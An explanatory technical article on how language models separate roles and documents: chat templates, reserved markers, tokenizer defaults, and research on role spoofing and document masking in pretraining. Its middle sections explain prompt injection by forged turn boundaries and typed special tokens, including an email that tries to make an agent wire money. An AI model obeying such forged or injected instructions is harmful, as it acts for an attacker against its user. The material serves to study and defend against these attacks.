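# How language models infer where one document or conversation ends and another begins

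## How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

A large language model predicts how a sequence of text continues. Chat assistants, and agents that browse the web or edit files for a user, run on such models. The user sees separate messages, each with a sender, but the model receives a single sequence in which software has joined the developer's instructions, the user's questions, the contents of web pages and files, and the model's own earlier replies. The model has to infer where each part ends and who wrote it. Developers mark the boundaries between documents, messages and conversations with special symbols, but models also use other cues, such as writing style, and the cues can conflict. Where the model places a boundary can then affect which instructions it follows and which requests it refuses.

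### Tokens, input vectors and attention

The sequence consists of tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, which the model receives as an id number. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and assigns the ids. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which becomes "token" and "ization". English text averages three to four characters per token. According to Qwen's documentation, the vocabulary has 151,646 tokens, and all but three come from an algorithm that builds frequent strings out of smaller ones. The other three are control tokens, which represent no text and carry information about the sequence itself. A reserved marker is a control token that marks a boundary. It has its own id, and normally only the software around the model inserts it.

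Inside the model, each id selects one row from a large table of vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that training has adjusted. This input vector holds all the information the model starts with about a token. Successive layers then revise the vector at each position, and positions exchange information through a mechanism called attention. The model computes a query vector qᵢ for the current position i and a key vector kⱼ for each position j up to and including i. The weight of position j is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, and position i receives an average of the information at these positions, using those weights. Because training also shapes the queries and keys, a model can learn to attend strongly to the nearest reserved marker, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

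The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Hugging Face, which hosts most openly available models, stresses in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens" and that a model trained for conversation continues it as any other model would.

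Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) observe in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that people can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two arrive by different routes, whereas a model's earlier reasoning is in the same string as the user's request and the text of any web page it has fetched. Anyone who edits that string changes the model's record of what happened, so if they delete a turn, the model has no record of that exchange.

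### One exchange as messages and as a stream

Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the documentation for a family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), includes an example conversation about solving an equation. An application would store it as a list of five messages, each with some content and a role, which is the source the application assigns to the message. The first is a system message with the date, the names of two available tools and a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The second is the user's message, which asks for the solutions of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The third has the role of assistant, which is used for the model's own output, and contains a query to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. The fourth is a tool message containing the service's answer as structured data. The fifth is the assistant's reply to the user, which gives the solutions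 as 4 and ±i√6.

A chat template, the formatting rule that developers publish with a model, turns this list of messages into one stream of tokens. Llama's template begins with a marker for the start of the prompt. It then writes each message as a turn, which consists of a header, the message text, and an end-of-turn marker. The header is a word for the role, such as "system" or "user", between an opening and a closing marker. The system turn comes first, and the user's turn follows immediately. The template ends with an "assistant" header and leaves the rest of that turn for the model to write.

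The model then generates a tool-call marker, the query and an end-of-message marker. It cannot run the query itself, so the surrounding software runs it and appends a header with the role name "ipython" (Meta's name for the tool role), the service's response, an end-of-turn marker and another assistant header. The model then generates its reply and an end-of-turn marker. The final stream contains 17 reserved markers.

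| Reserved marker in the finished stream | Times | Function | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of sequence | 1 | Opens the prompt | Software |
| Header opening | 5 | Precedes each role name | Software |
| Header closing | 5 | Separates the role name from the text | Software |
| Tool call | 1 | Opens the query to the tool | Model |
| End of message | 1 | Pauses generation until the tool answers | Model |
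| End of turn | 4 | Closes the system, user and tool turns and the final reply | Software three times, model once |

The role names are ordinary tokens. The word "user" can appear anywhere in a web page, and it is a label only when it appears in a header. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), a model is meant to identify who wrote a passage by finding the most recent reserved marker and reading the role name after it. A model that followed this rule would never need to consider the passage's content or style.

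The fixed tokens between the end of the user's text and the first token of the model's answer are called the template region. In the example, they are the end-of-turn marker and the assistant header. These tokens affect what the model does next. According to Hugging Face's guide, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it if the software leaves out the assistant header. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how the company's models should behave, states that the application always sets the role, and the model generates the content and the end of the turn.

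None of these conventions is universal. A Hugging Face guide shows two chat models that different developers trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, and whose templates use different markers for the same conversation. Each model learned the meaning of its own markers in the later training, and Hugging Face expects a model given the wrong ones to perform drastically worse. Formats also differ in what they treat as a separate source. Llama's format gives tool results their own role name. Qwen's documentation describes them as "special user messages", and its template places them inside a turn whose role name is "user", so only a pair of tool-response tags separates the user's words from the text of a web page.

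### Ends of documents, starts of prompts and ends of turns

Llama's stream contains a beginning-of-sequence token and several end-of-turn markers, but no end-of-text token. These three kinds of token are easy to confuse, partly because software libraries use overlapping names for them.

The end-of-text token comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of documents. Developers pack several documents into one fixed-length training sequence to use computing time efficiently. Qwen's developers insert an end-of-text token after each document to signal that the next one is unrelated. In the Llama family, only base models, which have had no further training, generate this token, and their output ends there.

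Some models, such as Llama, use a single beginning-of-sequence token at the start of the stream, while Qwen uses none. Either the tokenizer or the chat template may add this token, and if both do, the stream starts with two. Hugging Face advises developers to check for this, because duplicated tokens hurt performance.

The end-of-turn marker closes one message in a conversation that may continue. The template inserts it in messages that already exist, but the model has to generate it to end the reply in progress. Because a language model can always supply probabilities for another token, the serving software, which runs the model and passes text in and out, keeps a short list of stop tokens and ends generation when the model produces one. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* documented an early version of this arrangement for developers, and the Korean edition of the page,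 *채팅 태그 언어 ChatML(미리 보기)*, recommends putting the end-of-message marker on the stop list so that generation halts where the message ends. Without such a rule, generation would continue past the end of the reply, and the most likely continuation is another message from the user.

Many software frameworks support only one kind of ending, which they call "end of sequence". Qwen has no end-of-sequence token in the strict sense, but its developers enter its end-of-turn marker under that name to work with these frameworks. The token labeled "end of sequence" may therefore mark the end of a document in one model and the end of a turn in another.

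### From typed labels to reserved markers

Early users of language models labeled the turns of a conversation by hand. Ye and colleagues recount that a model of the GPT-3 generation (2020), given only a question, might continue with another question. People learned to type "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The training text contained plenty of dialogue in that form, so an answer became the likely continuation. The labels were ordinary text that anyone could type anywhere.

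OpenAI moved the labels into software with Chat Markup Language (ChatML). *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (Rickard, 2023) reported on 2 March 2023 that OpenAI had released the format along with programmatic access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's description of ChatML survives in a copy that the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023) posted as *openai's chat markup language*. It shows a conversation in two notations. One is a list in which each marker is a separate object from the text strings around it. The other is a single string, which OpenAI labelled "unsafe" because a user could type a marker's characters into a message. OpenAI compared this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and careless software runs them. It also hoped that the format, by making the source of each piece of text explicit, would offer a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" such injections.

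Other developers made the same change a little later. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* says that the company's first tokenizer treated its instruction labels, which were bracketed abbreviations, as ordinary text of about three tokens each, so a user who typed a label inside a message broke the template. Later versions replaced the labels with reserved markers that exist "only as a token ID" and did not appear in training until the conversational stage. The documentation gives them written forms for human readers. Qwen's *Tokenization note* describes its markers similarly, but says only that "in theory" they do not exist in input text.

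Developers later added a tool role to these formats for the results of function calls, and agents came to receive almost everything from the outside world through it. Developers also needed a place for the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before answering. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the Harmony format for the open-weight gpt-oss models lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A tool message carries the specific tool's name instead of a generic role name. Each assistant message also belongs to one of three channels: one for reasoning, one mostly for tool calls, and one for the answer that the user sees.

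In Harmony, the model writes more of the boundaries itself. It can end its reasoning with an end-of-message marker, open a new assistant message and write the answer without stopping. Two other markers stop generation, one when the answer is complete and the other when the model calls a tool. Before the next turn, the software replaces the answer's stop marker with a plain end-of-message marker and, in most cases, deletes the reasoning, so the model later reads an edited version of its earlier turn.

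### One reserved marker or six ordinary tokens

Whether someone can type a reserved marker depends on the tokenizer and its settings, although Mistral's account suggests that nobody can. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) use the marker that opens each turn in Qwen3. The tokenizer can convert its twelve characters into either six ordinary tokens or the single reserved id that appeared at every real turn boundary in the model's conversational training. Both versions decode to the same characters, so a log of the conversation looks the same either way, but the model works with input vectors, which differ. The six-token version is a lookalike marker, meaning text that reads like a reserved marker but reaches the model as ordinary tokens.

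Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from another model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. By default, its tokenizer converts the text that marks the assistant's turn into the single id 32001. With an option that splits special tokens, it converts the same characters into 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958, where 29989 is the vertical bar. Willison relays this explanation from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who considered the default a security hole.

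Whoever runs the serving software, not the person typing, decides whether the model receives a marker's characters as the reserved token or as ordinary text. They often do so by leaving a default they never checked, and defaults differ between libraries. According to Hugging Face's reference pages, its tokenizers keep the characters together as the reserved token unless the developer sets the splitting option. OpenAI's tokenizer library, of which GeneNetwork hosts a copy, raises an error when it finds a marker in the text. According to a comment in the code, these tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour. PyTorch's documentation includes a wrapper around that library that suppresses the error and encodes the characters as ordinary text.

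*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, selecting those with a chat template, at least one usable marker and a tokenizer that would load safely. With default settings, every model's tokenizer turned a marker's characters inside a user message into the reserved id. This happens because these tokenizers search the text for entries in a table of added tokens before they split up the rest. The same function handles both the template, which has to be able to write markers, and the message, which should not be able to.

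In the audit, 99.6 percent of the tokenizers also converted the characters when the text went through the standard function for applying a chat template, which Willison had hoped would prevent the problem. With the splitting option on, 56.6 percent of the tokenizers still produced a reserved id. The option covers only tokens that the model's publisher has registered as special, and many publishers leave out the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations.

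These audits seem to contradict Edelman and colleagues, who write that reserved markers can never appear in message content, but the two groups are mostly describing different settings. Edelman and colleagues state the design principle, which large commercial services appear to enforce. Ye and colleagues report, for example, that a user who types a reasoning marker into Claude, Anthropic's assistant, cannot produce the real token. Yang and colleagues examined tokenizers as people download them, before an operator has added any filtering. A company that runs an open-weight model with the usual tools should assume that typed markers become real ones unless it has checked.

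To prevent this, an application needs to know which characters came from the template and which from a message, but it loses that information when it joins them into one string. After that, nobody can tell a legitimate marker from an injected one, according to the documentation of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own hardware. The program now labels each stretch of text to show whether it came from a user, so that the server can encode it accordingly.

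### Authority and prompt injection

Roles began as a way to get answers out of a text predictor, but they now carry authority. In the instruction hierarchy, system instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything in tool output. OpenAI's Harmony guide gives the order for its models, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that every instruction has an authority level and that the higher one wins in a conflict. Text at the bottom of the ranking has no authority by default. The 2024 Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, requires models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, not orders.

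Prompt injection is an attack on this arrangement in which someone places text in a model's input to make the model act on instructions from a person without authority. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an email that asks the recipient's AI agent to wire money to a certain account. The user wanted the agent to read the email, but the sender had no authority to instruct it.

An injection can work in two ways. It may persuade the model to set the hierarchy aside, such as by inventing an emergency, or it may leave the hierarchy intact and mislead the model about who is speaking. The simplest way to mislead the model about the speaker is a forged boundary, which is text inside one message that imitates the end of that message and the start of another. For example, an email might contain what looks like the end of the tool result followed by a new user turn. A model that accepts the forgery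 and obeys the "user" has applied the hierarchy correctly but misidentified the source. More training in whom to obey does not obviously help, because the mistake happens earlier, when the model decides where the email ends.

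## What theory and a toy model say about tracking boundaries

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs only two layers of attention to assign roles by reading the role name after the latest reserved marker. Yet text that merely resembled a new user turn misled every model that Edelman and colleagues tested. They argue that several rules for assigning roles work almost equally well on ordinary conversations, so training on those conversations doesn't necessarily produce the one rule that withstands forgery. They support this with a transformer whose weights they chose by hand and with small transformers that they trained from scratch.

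### Why the easy rule takes two layers

The rule works much like an induction head, an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. In the sequence "A B C A", an induction head predicts B. First, each position records the token just before it. Then the current position finds an earlier position whose recorded token matches its own token, and copies the token there. The second step depends on the first, so they normally occupy two layers. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a single layer can perform the task only if it is exponentially larger than a sufficient two-layer network. To track roles, the first layer marks which role names come right after a start marker, and the second finds the latest of them.

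Boundaries are harder to track without markers. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences of number pairs in which the relation between the numbers switches once, at an unmarked point. The paper's hand-built transformer makes a prediction for each possible switch point, then averages the predictions, giving more weight to switch points that better explain the data. It uses one attention head (one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel within a layer) if the switch point is known, as it would be with a marker, but one per candidate otherwise. For a switch anywhere from the 10th to the 20th pair, as in the paper's experiments, that means eleven heads. A more efficient design might need fewer.

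In an intermediate case, a prompt has delimiters but the model doesn't know which token is the delimiter. *A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks* (2023) proposes that a transformer could choose the split that makes the resulting pieces most probable, given its pretraining. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate delimiters. A model that worked this way would treat a lookalike marker as a real delimiter wherever the surrounding text made the split plausible.

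### The hand-built transformer

Edelman and colleagues' construction handles conversations among a user, an assistant and a tool. Each message consists of a reserved start marker, a role name, a colon, the content and a reserved end marker. While the assistant replies, the network must determine whether the preceding message came from the user or the tool. An attacker can rewrite that message's content and put lookalike markers in it, but cannot add or remove reserved markers. For simplicity, the construction treats a lookalike start marker as a single token.

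Every ordinary token x has a content score, which compares its probability in user text, Dᵤ(x), with its probability in tool text, Dₜ(x):

ℓ(x) = log [Dᵤ(x) / Dₜ(x)]

Positive scores favour the user as the source, negative scores favour the tool, and markers score zero. If tokens are independent, the sum of their scores is the logarithm of how many times likelier the whole text is if it came from the user than if it came from the tool.

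Some evidence suggests that transformers can learn to add scores like these. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 two-layer networks, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens in which a hidden cause influenced two visible effects. If each effect matches its cause with probability 0.8, one effect contributes log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the evidence. Two effects that agree contribute 2.77, and two that conflict cancel out. The networks' internal vectors roughly tracked this quantity, even for combinations withheld from training, and altering the vectors changed the predictions in the way expected from probability theory.

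In the construction's first layer, position j gives each position k up to and including j an attention score of −λ(j − k − 1)². The score is highest for the token just before j and falls with distance from that token. A small λ spreads attention over several nearby tokens, and a large λ concentrates it on the preceding one. The layer stores three averages at each position: the content score Cⱼ, the share of attention on reserved start markers (realⱼ) and the share on lookalike start markers (fakeⱼ). At the marker that opens the assistant's reply, Cⱼ summarizes the end of the preceding message. At a role name, realⱼ and fakeⱼ record whether a start marker comes before it and which kind it is.

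The second layer decides where to read. It scores each position as follows:

score(j) = κj + γmⱼ + β(nⱼ + realⱼ + η·fakeⱼ)

Here mⱼ is 1 at a reserved start marker and nⱼ is 1 at the word "user" or "tool"; both are 0 elsewhere. The κ term favours later positions, the γ term favours the reserved markers that hold the content summaries, and the β term favours role names that follow a start. The weight η, between 0 and 1, sets how much a lookalike start counts.

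The layer computes a weighted average of (1 − w)Cⱼ + w·rⱼ over the positions it attends to, where rⱼ is +1 for "user", −1 for "tool" and 0 for any other token. A positive result means user. The network uses only content when w and β are zero and γ is large. It uses only role names when w is 1, γ is zero, and λ and β are large, and η then determines whether a forged header can supply a role name. Intermediate settings combine content and role names.

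### A worked example

Suppose that user and tool messages draw their tokens from these two distributions:

| Token | Probability in user text | Probability in tool text | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 0.6 | 0.1 | +1.79 |
| "the" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Opening brace | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.79 |
| Role names and colon, together | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each role name, like the colon, is equally likely in both kinds of text. Suppose also that the first layer computes the content summary by giving equal weight to the last five content tokens. A message with three "please", one "the" and one brace then scores (3 × 1.79 − 1.79)/5 = +0.72, so it looks like user text. A message with three braces, one "the" and one "please" scores −0.72.

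The next example is a tool message that contains a forged user turn. The reserved start marker is at position 1, the role name "tool" is at 2, and tool-like text is at 4 to 8. Lookalike end and start markers follow at 9 and 10, then the word "user" at 11 and user-like text at 13 to 17. The real end marker is at 18, and the assistant's turn opens at 19.

The content rule computes +0.72 and outputs "user", which is wrong. With κ = 1, β = 100 and a first layer that attends only to the preceding token, the real "tool" scores 2 + 100 × 2 = 202 under the role-name rules. The forged "user" scores 11 + 100 × (1 + η), which is 211 if lookalike starts count fully (η = 1) and 111 if they don't count at all (η = 0). Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so at η = 1 the forged name gets about 8,100 times the weight of the real one and the network outputs "user". At η = 0 it outputs "tool".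 The two names tie at η = 0.91 rather than 1 because the forged one is more recent.

An attacker can also use either half of this forgery alone. A content-only injection puts user-like text in a tool message without any forged header, so it misleads only the content rule. A structure-only injection adds the forged header but follows it with tool-like text. The content score is then −0.72, which is correct, but a network with η = 1 still reads "user". Edelman and colleagues give the outcomes for all three rules:

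| Rule | Clean conversation | Content-only injection | Structure-only injection | Full injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the role from content | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Read the role name after a reserved or lookalike start | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Read the role name after a reserved start only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

### What the two theorems guarantee

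Theorem A.1 covers the two rules that read role names. It sets minimum values for λ and κ and fixes β in proportion to κ and to the maximum length T. Under those settings, a network with η = 0 finds the true role in every conversation of up to T tokens, whatever the attacker has written. With η = 1, it finds the latest "user" or "tool" that follows either kind of start, even if an attacker put it there. The proof works because a role name after a start scores at least β more than anything else, a gap too large for recency to close. For conversations of 256 tokens, β has to exceed 7,000.

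The theorem assumes that reserved markers never occur inside message content and that the assistant's own text contains no markers of either kind. The first assumption fails if the serving software turns typed markers into reserved ids, and Yang and colleagues found that tokenizers do this by default. The forged header then begins with a genuine reserved marker, and even the network with η = 0 assigns the wrong role. But some influence from content is harmless. In the worked example, the answers are guaranteed to stay the same if w is above 0.78.

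Theorem A.2 gives only a probabilistic guarantee for the content rule. It assumes that the tokens are independent draws, that the two distributions differ, and that both give every ordinary token some probability. The network then probably picks the role whose distribution produced the content, provided that the expected content score outweighs the effects of other words within the first layer's view, stray attention in the second layer, and chance. That role is correct for clean content, but if an attacker has filled a tool message with user-like text, it is the user role, so the theorem predicts that the network will mislabel the message.

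The bound is also loose. In the worked example, five tokens of user text give a positive score about 90 percent of the time, but a simplified version of the bound guarantees 95 percent only with about 96 tokens. Edelman and colleagues did not check whether their experimental distributions meet the theorem's condition.

Both theorems concern hand-chosen weights. They don't show that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its prediction error, would find those weights. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) makes the same distinction for a related two-layer construction, and it analyzes training only for a reduced version of the network.

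### The toy training run

To see which rule training produces, Edelman and colleagues drew four token distributions at random: one for user messages, one for tool messages, one for the assistant's replies to users and one for its replies to tools. A model can predict the assistant's tokens well only if it identifies who sent the preceding message. Messages averaged 32 tokens, and conversations had at most 256 tokens.

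Training had three stages. The first, which stands in for pretraining, lasted 500 steps of 512 conversations each. In 90 percent of these conversations, the messages ran together with no role names or markers. The other 10 percent had role names and ordinary structural tokens, which later served as lookalike markers. This mix imitates web text, which is mostly free-form but includes some labeled dialogue. The next 200 steps were instruction tuning, which teaches a model to take part in conversations. Every message now had reserved markers, and the model learned only from the assistant's content. The last 400 steps were adversarial training on misleading content. In half of these conversations, the content of user or tool messages came from the other role's distribution, but the correct reply still depended on the true role.

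The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the model's next-token probabilities were closer to the right reply distribution than to the wrong one. After instruction tuning, accuracy was nearly perfect on clean conversations, and structure-only injections had little effect, but content-only and full injections misled the model. After adversarial training, the model handled clean conversations and content-only injections well, but structure-only injections now misled it. Full injections still did too, though slightly less often. These results match the first row of the table after instruction tuning and the second row after adversarial training. The model never matched the third row, and three-layer models behaved similarly.

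The attention maps changed in the same way. After instruction tuning, almost all of the final token's attention went to nearby content. After adversarial training, it went to the latest role name that appeared to open a message, whether the marker before it was reserved or a lookalike. The maps are averages over 64 training runs, many of which produced very similar maps.

But attention maps can mislead. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Certain attention patterns predicted which rule a model would apply to new strings, but when the researchers disabled the heads that produced those patterns, they found that some had been making the model less likely to follow that rule. In the toy run, the attention maps and the errors both point to the same rule, which makes the reading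 more credible. However, Edelman and colleagues present their construction as an illustration and do not claim to have identified the trained circuit.

The toy data also make the failure on lookalike markers less surprising. About 25,600 of the pretraining conversations used the same tokens as real boundaries, and nothing in the later stages trained the model to stop relying on them. If real pretraining data contain less dialogue in a given format, a model may be less likely to accept forged markers in that format.

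### Why clean data cannot choose between the rules

In the construction, η appears only in the product η·fakeⱼ. A conversation without lookalike markers has fakeⱼ = 0 at every position, so every value of η gives the same internal vectors and role scores. The derivative of the prediction error with respect to η is therefore zero, and gradient descent on that error doesn't change η. Adding more such conversations doesn't change this, and neither does adversarial training on misleading content, which alters what the messages say but not their markers. In a trained network no single weight corresponds to η, so updates made for other reasons may change how the model treats lookalike markers, but training on these data doesn't specifically teach it to ignore them.

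On clean data, reading role names has only a slight advantage over using content. In the worked example, the content rule fails to identify the sender of about a tenth of five-token messages, whereas reading the role name always works. If the network averages over 32 tokens, the content rule fails less than 0.1 percent of the time, so a model that already uses content has little to gain from markers.

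When two rules fit the training data equally well, simplicity and chance help determine which one a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that a learner biased toward the shortest rule consistent with its data may pick one that fits only by coincidence. All 270 of the bracket models that Li and colleagues trained reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, but some had learned to count brackets and others to check their nesting. Which rule a model learned depended on its number of layers, a setting that penalizes large weights, and its random starting point.

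The variety of the training data can also matter. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove this for a simplified one-layer transformer, whose input at each position already includes the preceding token. The model sees a trigger token followed by an answer, then some filler, then the trigger again, and has to repeat the answer. In training, the filler before the first trigger was always as long as the filler after the answer, so the model could either look up the trigger or copy from a fixed relative position. Both methods were perfect on the training data, but only looking up the trigger works when the two lengths differ. Which one the model learned depended on this ratio:

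R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

Here q_ℓ is the probability of filler length ℓ. With a single length, R is 1. With ten equally likely lengths from 10 to 19, it is 0.14. The model learns to look up the trigger if R is below a threshold, which falls as the number of possible triggers rises. Varied data helped here because it weakened the positional signal competing with the lookup. Varying the clean conversations can't help with η, because they all leave the gradient at zero.

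The order of training may also favour content over role markers as a cue to who is speaking, because language models spend most of pretraining on text without role markers, where content is often the only clue. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found that small transformers first predicted tokens from their overall frequency in the sequence, then switched quite suddenly to predicting from the previous token. The models learned this better rule sooner when the researchers made overall frequency useless as a cue. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers, which often kept relying on texture if it had been highly reliable early in training. These are only parallels, though, and Edelman and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent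 must end up with either of the flawed rules.

### Signs of the same problem in larger models

Neither the theorems nor the toy run can show that a large model contains these mechanisms. But Edelman and colleagues found that large models differ in how much content and forged structure mislead them about who sent a passage. They also found that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against one kind of forgery gave little protection against the other.

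Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that a larger model used shortcuts to tell roles apart. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as material for the system's task or as a separate instruction. The model learned to treat it as material, and its success rate against one set of attacks rose from 10 to 90 percent. The researchers then swapped the contents of the system and user messages, which should have changed the answers of a model that relied on roles. The answers stayed largely the same because the model had learned to carry out certain types of task, whichever message they appeared in.

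Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem but exposed another, in which the model treated whatever text came first as the privileged instruction. Its accuracy on a simple password-checking test fell from 100 percent to below 50 percent when a few general sentences preceded the system's main instruction. Inserting empty tokens before that instruction, or just changing the position numbers the model received, also made it gradually stop treating the system's text as an instruction. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining gives models strong mechanisms for recognizing the first tokens of a text but weaker ones for role markers, which are rare in pretraining data.

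## Training experiments on where documents end

Document ends are common in pretraining data, unlike role markers. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained small models on web documents that averaged 1,243 tokens. At that length, a training sequence of 8,192 tokens holds six or seven documents. Developers can let the model infer where one document ends and the next begins, or they can block attention between documents. Several groups have trained otherwise identical models both ways and found mostly modest differences, which depend on whether the neighbouring documents are related.

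### Two documents in one sequence

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, describe the usual way to pack training sequences, which is to draw documents at random, join them with an end-of-text token after each, and cut the result at the sequence length. Suppose a sequence holds eight tokens, the first document is "The cat slept" and the second is "Prices rose again". In the grid below, each row is a token and each column is a position it might attend to. A filled square is a connection that always exists. An empty square is one that exists only without a document mask, which stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. The blank cells are later positions, which a token can never attend to.

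| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 The | ■ | | | | | | | |
| 2 cat | ■ | ■ | | | | | | |
| 3 slept | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | | | |
| 4 end of text | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | | |
| 5 Prices | □ | □ | □ | □ | ■ | | | |
| 6 rose | □ | □ | □ | □ | ■ | ■ | | |
| 7 again | □ | □ | □ | □ | ■ | ■ | ■ | |
| 8 end of text | □ | □ | □ | □ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ |

The mask removes 16 of the 36 connections, so the model estimates P(rose | Prices) instead of P(rose | The, cat, slept, end of text, Prices).

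In the unmasked case, the text about the sleeping cat doesn't help predict the second document. To predict well, the model has to detect the boundary and give little weight to anything before it. It could do this by finding the latest end-of-text token, much as it could find the latest role marker, but it could again use content instead, because the subject changes at "Prices". In the masked case, the software sets the blocked attention weights to zero, so nothing the model predicts within the second document depends on the first. Training therefore doesn't teach it to ignore an unrelated text. It still learns where documents stop, because it has to predict the end-of-text token after "slept".

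The mask still leaves one connection between the documents, because the model predicts "Prices" from the vector at position 4, which can attend to the whole first document. Developers can leave that prediction out of the training score. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports doing this for Beam, an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters. Reflection also used a document mask and a single end-of-text token per document. The report does not draw this conclusion, but if the end-of-text token counts as part of the document it closes, no scored prediction depends on the model having read one. Beam would then learn in pretraining to write the token but not to react to it.

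Reflection also restarts the position numbers at each document, so that "Prices" becomes position 1. Whether this matters depends on how the model encodes position. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a document mask but did not restart the numbers, because their models used rotary position encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between two tokens. "Again" is two places after "Prices" whether the numbers are 5 and 7 or 1 and 3. Restarting the numbers without a mask would be a mistake in such a model, because "The" and "Prices" would both be at position 1 and so appear to be no distance apart.

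### Documents cut in the middle

Packing also makes some sequences start in the middle of a document, with nothing to show that earlier text is missing. In an example from Ding and colleagues, five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens are packed into sequences of eight. Joining them end to end and cutting every eight tokens splits three documents, although only the longest was too long to fit in one sequence.

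A small mathematical example in the same paper shows how this can distort a model's reading of a real beginning. The first token of each string is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later token matches the first with probability p, which is above one half, and otherwise takes the other value. Model A trains on whole strings. Model B trains on strings whose first token has been split off into a separate sequence. Now both receive the opening token of a new string, and it is a 0. Model A correctly gives the next token probability p of being 0. Model B treats the opening 0 as a later token that only probably matches a missing first one, so its estimate is

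p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, model B's estimate is 0.68, and its expected prediction loss is about 7 percent higher than model A's. More data would not help, because model B already fits its own data perfectly. The gap shrinks as later tokens in the string reveal what the first one was.

Ding and colleagues avoid most cuts by taking the pieces from longest to shortest and putting each into the fullest sequence that still has room for it. On a web dataset of roughly a billion documents, this method needed only 0.0024 percent more sequences than joining the documents and cutting the result.

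### What a document mask changes

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from seven sources, including web pages, books and code. The models trained on the same documents but differed in how those documents shared a sequence. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. A model with a perplexity of nine is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

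| Documents in each sequence | Perplexity, 2,048-token sequences | Perplexity, 8,192-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no mask | 9.17 | 9.07 |
| From the same source, no mask | 8.83 | 8.85 |
| On similar subjects, no mask | 8.55 | 8.29 |
| Separated by a document mask | 8.41 | 8.08 |

The mask did best at both lengths and helped most with code. With the longer sequences, it cut perplexity on GitHub files from 7.50 to 5.01, and the share of factual questions the model answered exactly from memory rose from 8.0 to 11.0 percent. Training with the mask took about 4 percent longer. Putting similar documents together without a mask achieved about four-fifths of the mask's improvement in perplexity, so much of the harm seems to come from irrelevant neighbours rather than from attention across boundaries itself.

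Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison with a larger model of 13 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in sequences of 2,048. They compared three versions:

| Training sequences | Perplexity | Reading comprehension | Following the context | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined and cut, no mask | 9.64 | 46.7% | 40.6% | 12.16 |
| Joined and cut, mask | 9.53 | 47.9% | 42.4% | 11.79 |
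| Kept whole where possible, mask | 9.53 | 48.9% | 46.3% | 13.14 |

In some tests of whether a model follows the context, it answers questions about a passage in which the true answer has been replaced by a false one, so it has to rely on the passage instead of its memory. The summarization score, ROUGE-2, measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary.

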